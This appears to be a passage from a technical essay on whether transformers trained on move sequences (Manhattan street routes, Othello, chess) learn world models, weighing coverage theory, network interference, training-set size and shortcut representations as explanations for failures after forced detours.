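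A detour gives the model a history that the expert would not have produced. No route in the shortest-path set that Vafa and colleagues used contains a wrong turn, so every history with a wrong turn has frequency μ = 0, and the ratio d^π/μ is infinite. A random walk can produce any legal history, so the ratio is finite for a model trained on random walks.

A finite ratio can still be too large to be useful. Suppose every intersection has two exits, the destination can be ignored, and the program replaces half of the model's turns with random legal ones. The model then follows its preferred 40-turn route with probability 0.75⁴⁰, while a random walk follows it with probability 0.5⁴⁰. The ratio is 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. It is about 900 billion at a 1% detour rate and about 7,500 at 75%, so by this measure, more detours bring the test closer to the training data. But the random-walk model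 did worse at 75% than at 1%, so the ratio does not predict its results.

Coverage is better if the state is the current intersection instead of the history. The shortest-path set contains about 112 million turns, an average of 24,000 for each of the 4,580 intersections, so a detour usually leads to an intersection that appears thousands of times in the recordings. The legal turns depend only on the intersection, so a learner that knew its current intersection at each step could recover most of the street map by listing the turns that drivers took at each one.

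On the coverage account, the Manhattan failures occur because the recordings lack histories that contain detours and the network fails to treat such a history like a familiar one that ends at the same intersection. Coverage theory addresses only the missing histories. In Othello, a detour often creates a new board as well as a new history, so both kinds of state may be missing from the data.

### Which theorems carry over

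The basic concentrability inequality applies to any prediction, including a probe's prediction from a network's internal activity. It can therefore bound errors in a representation, but only when C is finite.

Most of the other results bound a policy's cost. Foster and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning is consistent with the shortest-path model's nearly perfect routes without detours, but it no longer applies when a program changes a turn halfway through a route. Ross and Bagnell's 2012 theorem bounds the cost of a policy planned in a learned dynamics model, but not the model's errors in places the policy never visits. Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound requires continuous actions, so it does not apply to board games or street directions.

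An infinite ratio removes a guarantee, but it does not imply that the model will fail. The recordings do not determine what the network does after a detour, just as they do not determine the off-road rules in the two-state road example. The network's behavior there depends on its design and training, and only a test can show what it is.

### How often a detour is fatal

At the 1% detour rate, the shortest-path model scores 0.69, close to the 0.67 (0.99⁴⁰) expected if every detour on a 40-turn route led to an illegal turn.

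This close match depends on some details of the test. The median intersection has two legal exits, so a random legal replacement should be the same as the model's own turn about half the time and change nothing. A nonfatal detour lengthens the route, which allows more chances for further detours. Short routes are more likely than long ones to avoid detours, which matters a lot when detours are common. The table compares several assumptions with the observed results.

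| Assumption or result | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|
| every replacement is fatal; 40 turns | 0.67 | 0.015 |
| every replacement is fatal; half the routes have 20 turns, half have 60 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| half the replacements change nothing, the rest are fatal; 40 turns | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| half the replacements are fatal, the rest add four turns; 40 turns | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| observed, random legal replacements | 0.69 | 0.08 |
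| observed, replacement with the model's least likely legal turn | 0.66 | 0.06 |

Quite different assumptions give similar numbers in the 10% column. The 1% column separates them better. The best comparison uses the last row, where the replacement equals the model's own turn only if there is a single exit. We would expect that row's 0.66 if nearly every detour led to failure.

The result for random replacements is harder to explain. If half of them changed nothing, at least 82% of routes should have survived, but only 69% did, which is more than two standard errors lower. The model trained on noisy shortest paths has the same discrepancy. Its routes average about 52 turns and 96% of them are legal without detours, so it should score 57% if every replacement makes the route fail and 74% if half change nothing, but it scored 52%. Perhaps the program rarely drew the turn the model had already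 chosen.

The Othello tournament model completed 66% of its games at the 1% rate and 5% at the 10% rate. If every detour were fatal, it would have completed 55% and 0.2%. Some detours were therefore harmless, or came so late that the model had few moves left in which to fail.

A modest error rate after the first detour is enough to produce these results. Suppose the model makes no errors before its first detour and errs on 5% of moves afterwards, which is about its error rate on unseen human games in Li and colleagues' test. It would then complete 67% of games at the 1% detour rate and 9% at the 10% rate. On this reading, the model keeps its knowledge of Othello after a detour, but the game no longer consists only of moves it would have chosen, and it errs about as often as it does in other people's games.

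These calculations show that the failures follow the detours. They do not identify the cause, because any explanation in which the model performs poorly on unfamiliar histories would predict the same numbers.

### Unfamiliar openings in chess

Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments also tested different degrees of unfamiliarity. The Lichess model's failure rate against a random opponent rose steadily with the number of random opening moves, from 10.7% after familiar openings to 49.5% after 60 random moves. We would expect this increase if the coverage account is correct.

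Game length may also explain part of the increase. The models break down in games longer than 150 moves, and a game that starts with 60 random moves has 50 fewer moves left before that limit than one that starts with ten. This affects the result for 20 random moves less, since those games have only ten fewer moves left.

The model's own moves can also bring the game back to familiar play. When it chose the moves for both sides and a program corrected white's illegal moves, it failed in 28.7% of games from training openings but only 20.3% after 20 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on skilled play tend to return to familiar sequences, which makes them look more reliable than they are. A driver who steers back onto the road recovers in the same way, but a random opponent keeps moving the game away from familiar play.

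Missing states cannot be the whole explanation. Balogh and Jelasity trained another model on the same Lichess games and had it predict the board as well as the next token. After 60 random moves, it failed in 34.3% of games, compared with 49.5% for the model trained without board prediction.

### Failures despite random training data

Narrow data does not seem to be the only problem, because a model trained on random sequences was also unreliable. Vafa and colleagues found that their random-walk model treated equivalent histories consistently for only half of the states they tested.

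*World Modeling in Transformers* attributes this result to difficult routes. In 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection, the network's internal activity identified the correct intersection for both histories, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept the histories the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The network represented the current location correctly in both cases, but made errors later in the trip.

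Many of these errors occur when the model has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the states on trips between randomly chosen places, where they are 54 times as common. This is a kind of coverage gap, although the training data still contains more than four million examples of such states.

The remaining explanation is interference inside the network, which represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space where 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation, so the directions overlap. In the difficult states, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Removing the interference from the network's activity cut the probability of an illegal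 turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. This is direct evidence that interference, which coverage theory does not include, causes many of the errors.

The same analysis found that a single forced turn disturbed the random-walk model's internal representation no more than an ordinary turn did. Repeated forced turns caused trouble because they took the car away from its destination and made the trip long. A single detour therefore does not meaningfully take this model outside its training support.

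Network design matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the Manhattan walks, while making layers wider made almost no difference. We would expect extra width to help if overlapping directions were the main limit in those models as well. But the tests used destinations at most 50 steps away, to avoid the long trips on which the interference is worst.

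Chess has a similar puzzle. A model trained on 10 million random games failed 97.2% of the time against an opponent that searched for positions where the model was likely to reply with an illegal move. Illegal moves accounted for 44.5 percentage points of this and wrongly predicted endings for 50.2, so the opponent could nearly always force some kind of failure but forced an illegal move less than half the time.

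This is consistent with coverage theory, because random games cover chess only in the sense that any legal game could occur. The attacks lasted 51.5 moves on average, about 26 of them by the opponent. If the opponent has 20 legal moves on each turn, a random player would make the same 26 choices about once in 10³⁴ attempts. The ratio d^π/μ is finite, but no training set could be large enough to make the resulting bound useful.

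The breakdown after 150 moves is also a coverage gap, since no training game was longer. But the gap may be in places in the sequence rather than kinds of chess position. GPT-2, the architecture these models use, learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places it does not reach. Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as evidence that the models lack a board representation that is independent of game length. Untrained vectors for late places could also cause the breakdown in a model that tracks the board well.

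### The number of games

The difference in training set size may explain much of the contrast between the two Othello models, since the random set was about 178 times as large as the tournament set. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained several networks on subsets of the same two collections. The table shows how often GPT-2 without previous language training predicted an illegal next move.

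| Training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| about 120,000 | 5.6% | not tested |
| 200,000 | not tested | 13.6% |
| 2 million | not tested | 10.4% |
| full random set | not applicable | below 0.1% |

With 20,000 games each, the model trained on human games made fewer errors than the model trained on random games. The same was true for six other network designs. The model trained on random games became almost perfect only with the full set, so randomness alone does not make a small training set sufficient.

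Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on games of the kind it had trained on, without detours, but their results suggest that a model trained on fewer random games would do badly with or without detours. If a model trained on 2 million random games makes an illegal move 10.4% of the time, independently at each move, it completes about one 60-move game in 700.

But the size of the training set cannot explain why the same tournament model goes from perfect games to frequent failures when a program replaces a few of its moves. More games might make the drop smaller but would not necessarily remove it, since the Lichess model trained on 16 million games and still became less reliable after unfamiliar openings.

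Randomness may also help training itself. In *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025), a simple transformer learned random walks much faster than deterministic ones, on which it did no better than chance. This doesn't explain the Manhattan results well, because the shortest-path model had no trouble learning its training task.

### Missing actions instead of missing states

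A recorded expert move shows that one move is legal but gives no information about the others. An illegal move and a legal blunder may both be absent from the recordings, so next-token training gives the model no signal to distinguish them. A model could therefore be unreliable because its data lack some actions, even if the data contain every state it will encounter. The data would also contain few examples of where unusual moves lead, and the model needs such examples to track the state after a detour.

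The chess models trained to predict every legal move allow a partial test. If missing actions were the main problem, these models should be about equally reliable whatever kind of game the positions came from. The last column of the table gives the share of games with an illegal move divided by the average number of moves after the opening.

| Training games | Recorded moves | Illegal moves on unseen games of the same kind | Games with an illegal move against a random opponent | Illegal moves per 100 moves |
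|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 48 million | 4.6% | 76.2% | 0.95 |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 37 million | 3.3% | 98.9% | 2.0 |
| 10 million random | 969 million | 0.15% | 6.2% | 0.05 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 642 million | 0.09% | 17.8% | 0.14 |
| 16 million Lichess | 1,138 million | 0.02% | 15.1% | 0.11 |

The models trained on purposeful games made fewer errors than the random-game models on games like their own, but more against a random opponent. The most convincing case is the Lichess model, which trained on more recorded moves than the largest random-game model. It made about a seventh as many errors on familiar games, but was more than twice as likely to make an illegal move against the random opponent. Since all the models had the same kind of target, the likely cause is the difference in the states they trained on.

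Changing the targets while keeping the Lichess games gives a complementary result. With all legal moves as targets, the error rate on unseen Lichess games fell from 0.15% to 0.02%. Against the random opponent, the number of illegal moves per 100 moves stayed at about 0.1. More complete targets taught the model a great deal about familiar positions, but that did not make it more reliable in unfamiliar ones. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new targets. A model trained on them no longer imitates human players, so its own moves take it farther from human positions.)

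This evidence favours the coverage account, with some reservations. The random opponent produces positions much like those in random games, and nobody tested the random-game models on human positions. The sets also differ in the number of moves. With each of the three large sets, a similar share of games, more than 70%, ended in a failure that Balogh and Jelasity classify as neither an illegal move nor a wrong ending. Many of these games probably passed 150 moves.

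### Shortcuts on well-covered data

A network trained on data with good coverage could also predict that data well without organizing what it has learned around the true state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a trained network generalizes from a few examples of a new task.

For a game with a finite number of states, the test works as follows.

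1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small number of inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels many times.

The labels depend only on the state, so a network that organizes its inputs by state should give two histories the same prediction if they lead to the same board. The R-IB score is how often it does so. The D-IB score is 1 minus how often it gives the same prediction to histories that lead to different boards. As with compression and distinction, a good score on only one is little evidence that the network organizes its inputs by state.

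On Othello, the networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead of by the full position. This shortcut helps with next-token prediction, but it can merge states whose legal moves differ later, like those after "left" and "right" in the two-column disk game. More data of the same kind may not remove the shortcut, because a model can predict each next move well while merging or separating boards incorrectly.

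The random-walk model of Manhattan also gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns. According to *World Modeling in Transformers*, this protects the model when it mistakes one intersection for another, because the turn it chooses is often legal at both. The model can then use its memory of recent positions to correct its current one. Grouping states by legal moves therefore does not always indicate a bad map.

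In the physics experiment of the inductive bias study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately even in new solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems.

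Missing states don't obviously explain the failure, because the network predicted the orbits so well. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with up to 20 billion training tokens and that its cause remained unclear. The paper proposes an explanation based on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to learn.

However, a network can predict orbits without Newton's law, just as Kepler accurately described them as ellipses without a theory of force. The experiment shows that good coverage and accurate predictions do not guarantee the representation a physicist would expect. It does not show that shortcuts cause the failures after detours, because it tested the network on a new task, predicting a force, while those failures occurred on the original task of continuing a route legally. A link between shortcuts and failures is more plausible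 for tasks that need the state, because networks with higher probe scores also did better when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them on such tasks.

The random-walk model shows that sequence models can learn more than shortcuts. Researchers changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether its next move reached the destination from there. The move reached the destination in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, so the model uses its internal map to choose moves.

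### Varying only the states

A cleaner experiment would train identical networks on two sets of Manhattan histories. One set would contain shortest routes. In the other, a program would make a random legal turn at 5% of steps and then follow the shortest route from the new position. Both sets would have the same number of histories of each length, and each intersection would be the current position as often in one set as in the other. The target would always be the full list of legal turns. The sets would then differ only in how the car got to each intersection.

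If missing histories cause the failures, only the network trained on shortest routes should fail after detours. If the cause is the number of examples or the incomplete targets, the two networks should do equally well, because the experiment keeps both factors equal. Another version of the experiment could exclude all detours in one neighbourhood from the training data. A network that has learned the street map should still handle detours there, while one that has learned separate rules for recovery might not.

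In this design, the coverage ratio would be small for typical histories. Suppose the test makes detours at 10% of steps and a 40-turn history contains four of them. That history is 2⁴ · (0.90/0.95)³⁶, or about 2.3, times as likely in the test as in the training data. The largest possible ratio is still 2⁴⁰, for a history made entirely of detours, which almost never occurs.

The chess models with complete targets come close to this experiment, particularly the pair trained on 500,000 games each, but their training sets are not matched for the number of moves or how often each position appears. Hansen and Wang's video experiment also fixed the tasks and the number of episodes, but the choice of actions varied along with the states.

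*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison in an artificial world with 1,024 states. Taking action A and then action B always leads to the same state as taking action C. The researchers removed a tenth of the C transitions from the training data and tested whether a transformer could infer them. One version of the data kept the two-step paths through A and B that led to the same states as the removed transitions, while the other left out those paths too.

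| Training objective | Paths through A and B included | Paths removed |
|---|---|---|
| predict the next state | 0% | 0% |
| compositional objective | 92% | 50% |

Every model was perfect on the transitions it had trained on. With the compositional objective, removing the paths lowered accuracy on the missing transitions from 92% to 50%. With next-state prediction, the model got none of the missing transitions right, even when they could be worked out from the training data. Better coverage therefore helped only the models trained with the compositional objective. None of the models played games or followed routes, so we cannot tell from this result how much the objective contributed to the detour failures.
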